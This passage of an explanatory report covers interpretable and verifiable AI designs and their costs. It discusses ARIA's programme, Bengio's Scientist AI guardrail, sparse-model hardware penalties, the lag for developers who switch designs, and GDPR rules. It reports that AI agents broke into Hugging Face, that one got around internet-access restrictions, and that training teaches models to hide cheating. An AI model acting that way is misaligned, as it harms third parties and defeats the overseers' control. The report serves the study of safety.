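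ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, which were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to the programme's website, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The programme, now directed by Ammann, turned to cybersecurity, where it saw the most urgent need and where results come faster. Dalrymple favoured demonstrating a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and other internet-connected infrastructure, and cited HACMS as a precedent.

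Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann wrote that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", and she aims to make society more resilient instead. She still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA dropped the machine-learning work because established models improved so quickly that a specialised alternative lost its purpose before anyone had built it. Nobody had yet attempted provable safety. The cancelled controller would have let developers compare a certified system directly with its uncertified rivals, which is the evidence they would most want before switching.

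### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped to invent deep learning, wants to learn the world model from data. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data. The other would answer questions by weighing what the theories predict. To act as a guardrail for another AI, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action $a$ causes harm, given the data $D$:

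$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)\; P(T \mid D)$$

Each theory $T$ is weighted in proportion to how well the data support it. Suppose the hospital robot's guardrail assigns 99% probability to the theory that the floor is dry, where a collision is almost impossible, and 1% to the theory that it is wet, where a collision is certain. The estimated risk is then about 1%, so a guardrail with a limit of one in 10,000 blocks the action. The earlier proof did not account for this danger because its model contained only one theory. The guardrail would have the same problem if none of its theories included wet floors.

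An average across theories can also hide a catastrophe that only one theory predicts. A 2025 paper summarised on Mila's *Pietro Greiner* page derives limits on the risk under the unknown true theory by searching for theories that are both cautious and plausible. Nobody can build a practical guardrail from this method until the problems the paper leaves open are solved.

No computer can add up every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would bring the network closer to the single correct answer, making it safer and more accurate. But with any finite amount of computing power, the network's answer is an estimate of unknown quality.

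LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system, has since worked on a different kind of proof. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals. The training data would separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the system could learn from what people write without adopting their aims. Training would also never reward the system for the effects of its answers. The system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers to cause serious harm, and nothing in training would push it towards that.

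This is a theorem about a training method, and it depends on assumptions that nobody has yet tested on a full system. LawZero proposes experiments to test them, and says the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor.

A strong guardrail could be expensive. Bengio said at the launch that it must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and that training it would take resources on the scale of the leading AI systems, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. If the guardrail needed as much training compute as the agent, the developer's training bill would double, and the developer would also have to run the guardrail before each of the agent's actions.

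LawZero started with $30 million from donors including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and later gained support from the Gates Foundation. In Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio says he is now convinced that people can build AI without hidden goals. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff and was seeking money from the Canadian government to grow and pay for computing.

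LawZero's published results so far are mostly theory. Its *Research* page describes one set of experiments, in which existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activations. The page lists no results from a trained Scientist AI.

Bengio has since brought his plans forward. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, he concluded that things could go wrong sooner than he had thought. He says in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that LawZero now has shorter-term goals. It wants to demonstrate a way of training AI that doesn't teach it to cheat and hide the cheating, as he says current training almost systematically does. Its first product would be a guardrail for other companies' models. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, told Patriquin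 that a new model to rival ChatGPT or Claude might come "at the end".

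## What would a developer have to rebuild?

How much a developer would have to rebuild depends mainly on the design it chose. Weight-sparse models are so poorly suited to existing chips and software that a developer would have to replace much of both. A concept-based model runs on existing hardware but needs labelled text and a new training method. A developer that pairs a dense model with a checker can leave the model unchanged, but would have to develop specifications and, for actions in the physical world, world models.

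### How graphics processors handle scattered weights

Training or running a large model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which developers do on graphics processors. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues describe how recent Nvidia processors carry out a multiplication:

1. A copying unit moves a tile, a solid rectangular block of numbers, from main memory into a small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units.
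2. Specialised matrix units multiply whole tiles, working on blocks of up to 128 by 256 numbers.
3. The processor applies any remaining operation, such as the nonlinear function, and writes the result back to main memory.

This is fast because each transfer delivers thousands of numbers and the matrix units use each of them many times. The matrix units of an H100, a widely used data-centre processor, can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for all its other arithmetic units together.

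Tiles are inefficient when the nonzero weights are scattered. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a 128-by-256 tile holds about 33 nonzero weights and more than 32,000 zeros. The software can either multiply the zeros too, which wastes almost all the work, or pick out the nonzero weights individually and multiply them on the slower units.

The slower units run at about a sixteenth of the speed of the faster ones, so in theory they should finish sooner when fewer than 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they did so only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers takes extra time. At a break-even point of 1%, the slower units do a hundredth of the multiplications in the same time, so each useful multiplication takes about 100 times as long as in a dense model.

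Structured sparsity, in which the zeros follow a fixed pattern, recovers a little of this. Nvidia's matrix units can skip zeros if at least two weights in every group of four neighbours are zero. That doubles the speed at best, and Gao and colleagues usually gained less. In their sparsest models, the processor would still handle about 500 numbers for each useful one. Zeroing entire tiles would save far more, but each neuron in a surviving tile could then have 128 or more connections, too many for people to trace easily.

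Activation sparsity mostly avoids the problem because the weights stay dense. The larger ParityTransformer was only moderately slower per token than a dense model.

### Would purpose-built chips solve the problem?

Gao and colleagues think no chip could make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones. A chip built for dense matrices can pass numbers through a regular grid of multipliers along short, fixed wires. With scattered weights, the chip must be able to send a number from any place in memory to any multiplier. The extra wiring takes up space that a dense chip would fill with more multipliers.

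This is a good reason to expect a permanent gap, but it does not establish its size. A special chip might make a hundredfold penalty much smaller, and Gao and colleagues give no estimate. Their argument is also about the resources each multiplication takes, so it leaves open whether a better sparse model could need fewer multiplications.

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Hooker was more optimistic. She expected the next few generations of chips or specialised software to fix the hardware's poor handling of scattered zeros, because companies wanted to use such zeros to compress models. Chips that supported some sparsity were already on sale. Five years later, Gao and colleagues could use the two-in-four pattern, but they still had no efficient way to train with scattered weights.

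Hooker calls the broader problem the hardware lottery, in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. This problem once held back neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow at multiplying matrices to train networks with many layers. That changed in the 2000s, when researchers began using graphics processors designed for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two conventional cores and four graphics processors.

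Hooker's more recent example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. It ran reasonably well on conventional processors but very badly on chips optimised for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that if chipmakers keep optimising for standard transformers, text diffusion models such as Steerling-8B may also lack efficient hardware, even if they would be better in the long run.

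According to Hooker, a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop. Leading AI companies could afford ten times that amount, but they would find the wait harder to justify. To recover their costs, chipmakers also need a use for the chip that will last more than three years. Nobody has yet shown that a weight-sparse model could be a useful product, so there is little demand for a chip designed for such models, and without the chip the product is harder to build.

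*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) suggests that researchers can help create a market for hardware by writing software and algorithms for it before it is widely available. This is more likely to work for forms of sparsity that also save money, because companies would then buy the chips even if they didn't care about interpretability.

A concept-based model such as Steerling-8B needs no special chip, and proof checkers run on conventional processors. The main exception among verifier-based designs is Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, in which every graphics processor would run a program only if it came with a valid proof, so the industry would have to replace its chips.

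### Low-level software and training recipes

Kernels are the small programs between the chip and the model that carry out single operations, such as multiplying two matrices. Gao and colleagues tried improving some of them. For example, they saved a lot of time finding the largest weights by searching for a cut-off value instead of sorting all the numbers, as standard software does.

Training is harder to speed up, because each layer needs three matrix multiplications at every step:

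- One computes the layer's output from its weights and input.
- Another uses the weights to pass the error signal back to the previous layer.
- The third multiplies the input by the error signal to work out how each weight should change.

Training a layer requires three matrix multiplications, which compute the layer's output, the gradient with respect to its inputs, and the gradient with respect to its weights. In an ordinary dense layer, all three require the same amount of arithmetic. Sparse weights can reduce the computation for the first two. The third doesn't involve the weights, so it stays dense, and the training method uses its results even for the zeroed weights. Training would therefore be at most three times as fast, even if better kernels meant the first two took no time.

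The optimiser also keeps running averages for every weight, and discarding most of those averages made training noticeably worse. Gao and colleagues think these problems can be solved, perhaps by choosing connections less often or by approximation. But many of the changes would have meant reorganising their code in ways that made new experiments slower, so they put off the work. As a result, OpenAI's most interpretable language models ran largely on software made for dense models.

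A training recipe consists of the settings and schedules that make a large run succeed. Gao and colleagues had to increase the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, as they removed connections. Without this change, removing connections gradually brought no benefit. Spreading the removal over 80% of training instead of half also helped their largest and sparsest models, but it meant training a fairly dense model for longer.

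A developer that switched to a concept-based model would have to learn from its own experience how to train it. Guide Labs recovered from its mistake with the masking schedule, but a similar mistake in a much larger run could waste months. A developer that only adds a checker can keep its existing training recipe.

Some knowledge does transfer between designs. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) point out in *Should attention be all we need?* that older convolutional networks became competitive with transformers on large image datasets after researchers gave them some of the same engineering improvements. Part of the interpretability tax in today's experiments may likewise come from immature methods and disappear with practice, but practice won't remove the part that comes from moving scattered numbers around a chip.

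### Serving the model to customers

A serving system runs the finished model. It typically groups requests from many users so that the processor can handle them together. It also stores results from earlier tokens so it doesn't have to recompute the whole conversation for each new one.

A weight-sparse transformer still generates text from left to right, so it could keep this arrangement, but it would need new kernels. It also uses more compute for every answer, which for a popular product could cost more than the extra training.

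Steerling-8B fills in blocks of text in any order, so software designed for left-to-right models does not suit it. A developer could avoid this problem by putting the concept module in a left-to-right model, as Madsen and colleagues did in their scaling experiments.

With a checker, the model runs as before, but the system has to hold back each answer until it passes. Failed answers go back to the model, and each new attempt takes more time and computing power. These delays are acceptable for software that a company will use for years, but they would make a chat service very slow.

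### Data, tests and staff

Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, using sample conversations, people's ratings of answers and automatically scored tasks. Nearly all of this material is text, so another language model can learn from it. The developer's existing model can also generate new training text. OpenAI's weight-sparse models learned from about 35 billion tokens of Python code generated by two of its dense models. But nobody has reported turning a weight-sparse model into a capable assistant, so it is unclear whether its circuits would stay small during post-training.

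The developer of a concept-based model also has to label the training text. Labelling took a small share of Steerling-8B's compute, and a developer could reuse the labels for later models, but changing the list of concepts would require another pass through the corpus. The developer of a verifier has to write specifications instead, and a verifier that judges physical actions also needs a world model. A company cannot reuse its sample conversations to write the specifications or build the world model, and it has to start this work again for each new field.

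Most tests of a model's abilities and behaviour need only its answers, so they work with any architecture. Tools that read a model's internal activations are less portable, but a developer has to refit them for a new dense model anyway. The larger task is to create tests for the claims made about the new architecture's interpretability or verifiability. The developer of a concept-based model would have to test whether the concept names match what the model represents, which standard performance measures do not measure. The developer of a weight-sparse model would have to check that its circuits describe what the full model does, and the developer of a verifier-based system would need outside experts to look for harms that the specification omits.

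Staff may be harder to replace than data. Fishman and Hancox-Li write that researchers have developed skills and intuitions about neural networks over many years, helped by standard software such as PyTorch and a huge published literature. Someone working on another approach has fewer tools and fewer ideas about what to try when an experiment fails. Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that the switching cost is extremely high, though they are mainly comparing neural networks with very different methods. The skills gap is smaller for Steerling-8B, because an engineer who knows transformers already understands most of it. AI agents that can write and convert code also reduce the labour, but the developer still needs people who can judge whether a circuit, label or specification is right.

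### How an early lead can become permanent

The economist Brian Arthur studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property he called increasing returns. His 1983 paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else has good reason to join it.

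His model also shows how a worse technology can win. Suppose $n_A$ people have already adopted technology A and $n_B$ have adopted B, and the next person would receive

$$\text{A: } 10 + n_A \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 8 + 3n_B$$

The first person chooses A, because they would get 10 from A and 8 from B. The second would get 11 from A and still 8 from B. After 100 people have chosen A, the next would get 110 from it, so B would need a subsidy of more than 102 to compete. If the first 100 had chosen B, the next person would have got 308 from B. A small subsidy at the start would have changed the outcome, and the subsidy needed grows with every adoption of A.

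Chance matters more when people have different tastes. Say that some people prefer B by an amount $m$, and that each earlier adoption adds $r$ to the value of either technology. Even they will choose A once

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{m}{r}$$

From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead can only grow. Which technology gets that far first may depend on the order in which people happen to choose. Arthur (1989) adds in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that expectations can make lock-in more likely, since people prefer a technology they think others will choose.

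Dense transformers fit much of this description, because each new user and researcher brings money, tools or knowledge that improves the next model. But a handful of AI companies are less locked in than Arthur's adopters, who have to choose at once and cannot influence the technologies. These companies can delay a decision or spend billions developing an alternative.

Economists also disagree about what counts as lock-in. A reference article on FindLaw uses a strict definition, under which a better alternative must exist, people must know about it, and switching must not be expensive. By that standard, AI is not locked in to dense models, because every readable alternative so far is less capable, more expensive or both. A weaker claim is that past investment makes dense models cheaper to continue, and that another design might have done better with equal support. This is plausible but hard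 to test. Fishman and Hancox-Li say the only way to find out would be to invest similar time and energy in the alternatives.

Fishman and Hancox-Li give examples of promising ideas that researchers neglected. Spiking neural networks, whose units respond only to changes in their inputs as biological neurons do, use much less energy but are difficult to run on standard hardware. Researchers have also ignored another feature of biological neurons, even though adding it often takes changing only one line of code. Fishman and Hancox-Li explain that most researchers do not care whether networks resemble brains. Interpretable designs may also be difficult to run on standard hardware and attract little interest from people who mainly want higher scores.

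*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) looked for signs of lock-in across the field. It used software to sort the papers in a large preprint database by topic and measured how varied the topics were. Topic variety had stopped growing in recent years. Research involving companies was less varied than academic research but more influential, and it concentrated on deep learning that needed large amounts of data and computing power.

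Arthur's theory would predict this pattern, but researchers might also converge on deep learning because it works best. Klinger and colleagues argue that even if it does, companies will tend to spend too little on alternatives. Maintaining alternatives benefits everyone if the leading design turns out to have serious flaws, but a company that pays for them captures only part of that benefit.

### Google DeepMind's case against rival designs

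In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans for keeping very capable AI safe and explain why the company expects the current approach to last. They chose methods that suit existing models, partly because they think very powerful AI could arrive by 2030. They support this choice with three claims about rival approaches.

The first is that the current approach has a large head start in money and expertise. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010, and the cost of training leading models grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024. Companies have to commit to such spending well in advance and cannot easily redirect it. As evidence of expertise, Shah and colleagues cite 6.8 million enrolments in 2023 in the AI courses of Coursera, an online education company. Enrolments are a poor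 measure of how many people can train a leading model, but the head start is hard to dispute.

They also claim that continued progress reduces the incentive to invest in alternatives. Research on an unproven approach is riskier and takes longer to produce a return, and switching might leave companies with equipment they can't use. ARIA's experience supports this, since it dropped its plan for a specialised machine-learning team when ordinary models improved quickly.

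Shah and colleagues' last claim is that no mature alternative shows similar promise. They admit that this is not decisive, because other sciences have changed direction unexpectedly. The claim also follows partly from the other two, since few alternatives will mature if few people invest in them.

Shah and colleagues expect the current approach to attract the vast majority of investment. They concede that if leading models keep needing exponentially more computing, and therefore more capital, companies will have a stronger incentive to look for a design that achieves the same results for less. This counterargument is even weaker for interpretable designs than they suggest, because sparse and concept-based models currently need more compute for the same capability. Rising costs make these models harder to afford, and would favor an interpretable design only if it were also cheaper.

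These claims apply less directly to most of the designs considered here than they seem to, because Shah and colleagues define the current approach broadly. Their definition covers any use of more data, more computing and better algorithms to drive learning and search, including language models that use outside tools. A sparse transformer, Steerling-8B and a language model with a proof checker all fit it. Shah and colleagues' examples of departures are computer copies of human brains and systems that hardly learn from data. Of the designs discussed so far, Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace the network with proved code comes closest to such a departure.

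### How much existing investment would a switch waste?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Much of that goes into data centres and their equipment, though not all of it is for training and running AI models.

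A company deciding whether to switch should count the future value its assets would lose, not everything it has spent on them. Money it has already spent and cannot recover is a sunk cost, which should not affect the decision because it is gone either way.

Suppose a developer paid $10 billion for processors that would earn another $6 billion running dense models. If they would earn $5 billion running concept-based models, switching would cost the developer $1 billion, regardless of the purchase price. If they could earn only $100 million running a weight-sparse model, the loss would be $5.9 billion. The developer could reduce that loss by renting out the processors or using them to keep serving its old models.

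Buildings, power connections and cooling systems would still be useful under any of these designs, and developers replace processors every few years anyway. A planned switch would therefore waste much less past investment than the figure of $725 billion a year might suggest. Future spending would be a greater problem for a developer of weight-sparse models, because each new dollar would buy far less capability than a competitor's.

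The table compares what a developer could keep under three designs. For chips, an activation-sparse model would be closer to the concept-based design, but it would need its own kernels and training recipe.

| Layer | Weight-sparse model | Concept-based model | Dense model with a checker or verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Usable, but very inefficient | Keep | Keep; add conventional processors for checking |
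| Low-level software | Rewrite for scattered weights | Keep most; add the concept module | Keep |
| Training recipe | Develop a new one | Adapt, with training on labels | Keep |
| Serving system | New kernels and far more compute per answer | Keep if the model writes left to right | Keep; add checks and repeated attempts |
| Post-training data | Probably reusable, but untested | Keep the text; add concept labels | Keep; write specifications and, for physical actions, world models |
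| Tests | Keep tests of behaviour; add tests of circuits | Keep tests of behaviour; add tests of labels | Keep tests of behaviour; add reviews of specifications and world models |
| Staff | Retrain many; add experts in sparse computing | Keep most; add people to define and check concepts | Keep; add experts in verification and in each field of use |

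## How far would a developer that switched fall behind?

A developer whose interpretable models need 8 to 14 times the compute of dense ones would be about 9 to 12 months behind rivals with the same budget. If its models needed 100 times the compute, the lag would be about 20 months, and at 1,000 times it would be about two and a half years. Even a 9-month lag is probably longer than the one between the best commercial models and the best models that anyone can download for free. A single firm therefore has strong reasons not to switch unless its rivals do too.

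### Turning extra compute into lost time

Developers get more from training each year because they use more compute and because better algorithms and data let them achieve the same result with less. Multiplying the two gains gives the growth in effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, a developer paying a tax $T$ is where its rivals were when they had $T$ times less. The lag, in years, is the time that growth takes to make up the difference:

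$$g^{\text{lag}} = T \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{lag} = \frac{\ln T}{\ln g}$$

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research institute that tracks the field, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. For algorithms, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. Together these rates give $g = 5 \times 3 = 15$. For a tax of 8,

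$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln 8}{\ln 15} = \frac{2.08}{2.71} \approx 0.77 \text{ years, or about 9 months}$$

Every further factor of ten in the tax adds about ten months.

The figure for compute growth is fairly solid, with a 90% interval from Epoch AI of 4 to 6 times a year. Estimates of the algorithmic gain vary much more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models on a single capability scale and looks at three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe. Within a family, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units each time the logarithm of compute rose by one. Frontier models gained another 0.297 units a year that extra compute could not explain, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year. Estimates of that factor ranged from 1 to 50, depending on the family used.

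Anson Ho, the lead author of both papers, later gave his own best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The table shows the lag in months for several of these rates, assuming compute grows 5 times a year in each case.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Tax of 8 | Tax of 14 | Tax of 100 | Tax of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
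| 2 times | 11 | 14 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 times | 9 | 12 | 20 | 31 |
| 6 times | 7 | 9 | 16 | 24 |
| 10 times | 6 | 8 | 14 | 21 |
| 50 times | 5 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, a 25-fold disagreement about algorithms changes the lag by a factor of only 2.4. Faster progress shortens the lag in months, but the developer that switched still has $1/T$ as much effective compute as its rivals.

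### What could make the lag longer

The example assumes that the tax holds at frontier scale, which nobody has tested. Training the larger ParityTransformer took roughly $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed $10^{26}$ operations, over 600,000 times as many. If the tax rose or fell tenfold between those scales, the lag would change by ten months.

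It also assumes equal compute budgets. A developer with twice its rivals' compute would face an effective tax of 4 instead of 8, and would be about 6 months behind instead of 9. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers already need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach a given capability, so some firms already have a larger handicap than the ParityTransformer's. But the paper also concludes that no firm is likely to stay in the lead without rapidly growing its compute, and a developer with weaker products may struggle to pay for that growth. If its compute grew 4 times a year while its rivals' grew 5 times, it would fall about another month behind every year.

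New algorithms would also have to work equally well in the new design. If none did, the tax would triple each year and the lag would grow by about five months a year. The record so far is more encouraging. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gain (measured in logarithms, at 2023 levels of compute) to replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training text. Sparse and concept-based transformers already benefit from both. They can also use better training data, which Ho suspects accounts for most of the recent progress. The danger for a developer that has switched is the next change of architecture, because an interpretable version of the new architecture might take years to arrive.

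Growth in compute may also slow. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) models how much a profit-seeking developer should spend on training, and finds that the current growth rate is too high under most of its assumptions about demand. If compute only doubled each year, the lag from a tenfold tax would rise from 10 months to about 15.

A developer that switched could take a shortcut by training its model on the output of a stronger dense model. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Catching up also seems to be faster in general than advancing the frontier. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match a capability some model has already reached falls 16 to 60 times a year. At those rates, a developer that needed ten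 times as much compute would fall only about seven to ten months behind. But someone has to keep training the dense teacher, and if the developer did that itself, it would have to pay for both models.

### The effect on prices

The training tax applies once per model, but the inference tax, the extra compute needed to answer users, applies to every query. The two can be very different. Most of the ParityTransformer's training tax comes from needing more text, which doesn't increase the compute needed per answer. Its slowdown per token, as little as 1.22 times for the larger model, gives a rough estimate of its inference tax. The real tax is probably higher, since a smaller dense model trained on more text could give equally good answers with less compute. For weight-sparse models, both taxes are a factor of 100 to 1,000.

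Suppose a service charges $10 per million tokens, of which $4 pays for computing and $6 covers everything else, including profit. With an inference tax $I$, the developer has to charge

$$\text{price} = 6 + 4I$$

to earn the same amount per token. With $I = 1.22$ the price is $10.88, which customers who value an interpretable model might accept. With $I = 100$ it is $406.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and a more recent headline from Epoch AI puts the factor at 13. At the paper's rates, the price of the $406 service would fall to $10 in roughly 19 to 28 months. By then, a rival that started at $10 would be charging about 25 cents.

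The developer could instead use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for each answer, for example by training a smaller model for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut inference compute about tenfold. For a developer already short of effective compute, the extra training compute would add another 10 to 20 months to the lag.

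### How much lag the market allows

Commercial developers usually keep their best models closed, meaning customers can use them but not download the weights. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks.

Open models may lag the frontier by more than four months. The average gap was 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. On cybersecurity tasks the lag is 6 to 7 months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, argues from private tests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A developer 9 to 12 months behind would still be selling a model less capable than one its customers could download.

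The formula can also be solved for the largest tax a developer could take on and stay level with open-weight models. At $g = 15$, a lag of four months corresponds to a tax of about 2.5, and seven months to about 4.9. No published estimate for a sparse model is that low. A concept module might stay within these limits. If it raised the loss by 1%, the extra compute worked out earlier would put the developer less than a month behind, and if it raised the loss by 5%, about four months. Nobody outside Guide Labs has measured which figure is closer. A dense model with a proof checker would have almost no lag of this kind.

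A developer that switched would find it harder to stay at the very top. Epoch AI counted 17 models that led its index after GPT-4 and up to June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, equivalent to a tax of 1.4. The median slightly understates how long leads last, because Epoch counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error or by the same firm, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini after 96 days. Still, only GPT-4, which led for 352 days in 2023 and 2024, has had a lead long enough to cover most of the ParityTransformer's lag.

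### Why one firm will not switch alone

AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up by building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. In a 2019 talk, *Current work in AI alignment*, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI, distinguished work that reduces the tax from work that gets developers to accept it. The interpretability tax is one form of the alignment tax, and a simple game shows why developers may refuse to accept it.

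Two developers share a market worth $10 billion. If both build the same kind of model, each earns $5 billion. If only one switches, the lag costs it $3 billion, which goes to its rival. Each dense model in use also costs both firms $1 billion in expected damage from accidents. One developer's profit, in billions of dollars, is then:

| | Rival stays dense | Rival switches |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stays dense | 3 | 7 |
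| Developer switches | 1 | 5 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns $2 billion more by staying dense. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up with $3 billion when they could have had $5 billion each. More generally, if lagging alone costs a firm $a$ and the accident risk from its own dense model costs it $h$, the firm will switch by itself only when

$$h > a$$

whereas both would gain from switching together whenever $h$ is above zero. Damage to anyone outside the two firms does not count towards $h$ unless the firms have to pay for it. A smaller tax shortens the lag and so lowers $a$, which means that a technical advance could make a switch profitable without any agreement.

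*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a harsher contest, in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything and each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the risk of disaster can rise when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to one another, or when they know more about each other's progress.

These models exaggerate the pressure in today's market, where a firm that loses the lead for seven weeks still has customers and often gets the lead back. They also leave out what the people running the firms want. It is easier to judge how much the pressure affects developers' decisions by looking at what they did in 2026, when several had to choose between caution and speed.

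### Pauses and calls for a slowdown in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to what the game predicts, since a firm with a large lead loses little by waiting. With a median lead of seven weeks, a firm would seldom be far enough ahead to take a long pause.

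OpenAI's behaviour fits less well. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company halted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It paused again in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, in the same week.

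A leading firm will therefore accept some delay on its own. But OpenAI did so after its systems had caused harm and a US senator had opened an investigation, so $h$ had become large and visible. The delay was also small compared with the lag from a new architecture. Two weeks of lost growth is equivalent to a tax of about 1.1, and unlike a pause, the lag lasts as long as the tax does.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown of "an extra year or two" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A tenfold tax delays a developer by about ten months at $g = 15$. If every leading developer switched to a design with that tax, they would all reach each new level of capability about ten months later, and none would fall behind the others. A two-year delay corresponds to a tax of 225, which is within the range for weight-sparse models. Amodei was asking for time to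 make AI safer and did not propose a change of architecture, but anyone who thinks a delay of one or two years is worthwhile should not reject a tenfold tax because of the delay alone.

His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. On its own, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which took it little time, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The steps that would slow a developer down depend on rivals and governments. Mark Zuckerberg soon implied that the industry did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported, and the Associated Press quoted President Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

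## Did explanation rules in the GDPR and the EU AI Act change which models firms use?

European explanation rules have changed what some firms tell people about automated decisions, but there is little evidence that they have changed which models firms use. The best example of a change comes from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, which in March 2026 replaced a secret score built from about 250 pieces of data with a published one built from 12. SCHUFA probably moved from one fairly simple kind of model to an even simpler one. Lenders also have other reasons to prefer simple models, and no published study appears to separate those reasons from the effect of the law.

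### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

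Articles 13, 14 and 15 require the firm to disclose "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions, along with their significance and likely consequences for the person. Article 13 applies when a firm collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 whenever the person asks.

Recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, says the safeguards for automated decisions should include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Article 22 does not mention an explanation. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

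Goodman and Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016) that the GDPR would in effect give people a right to have algorithmic decisions explained. They thought it might force firms to overhaul widely used algorithms, because a firm can explain a model's decision only if people can understand the model.

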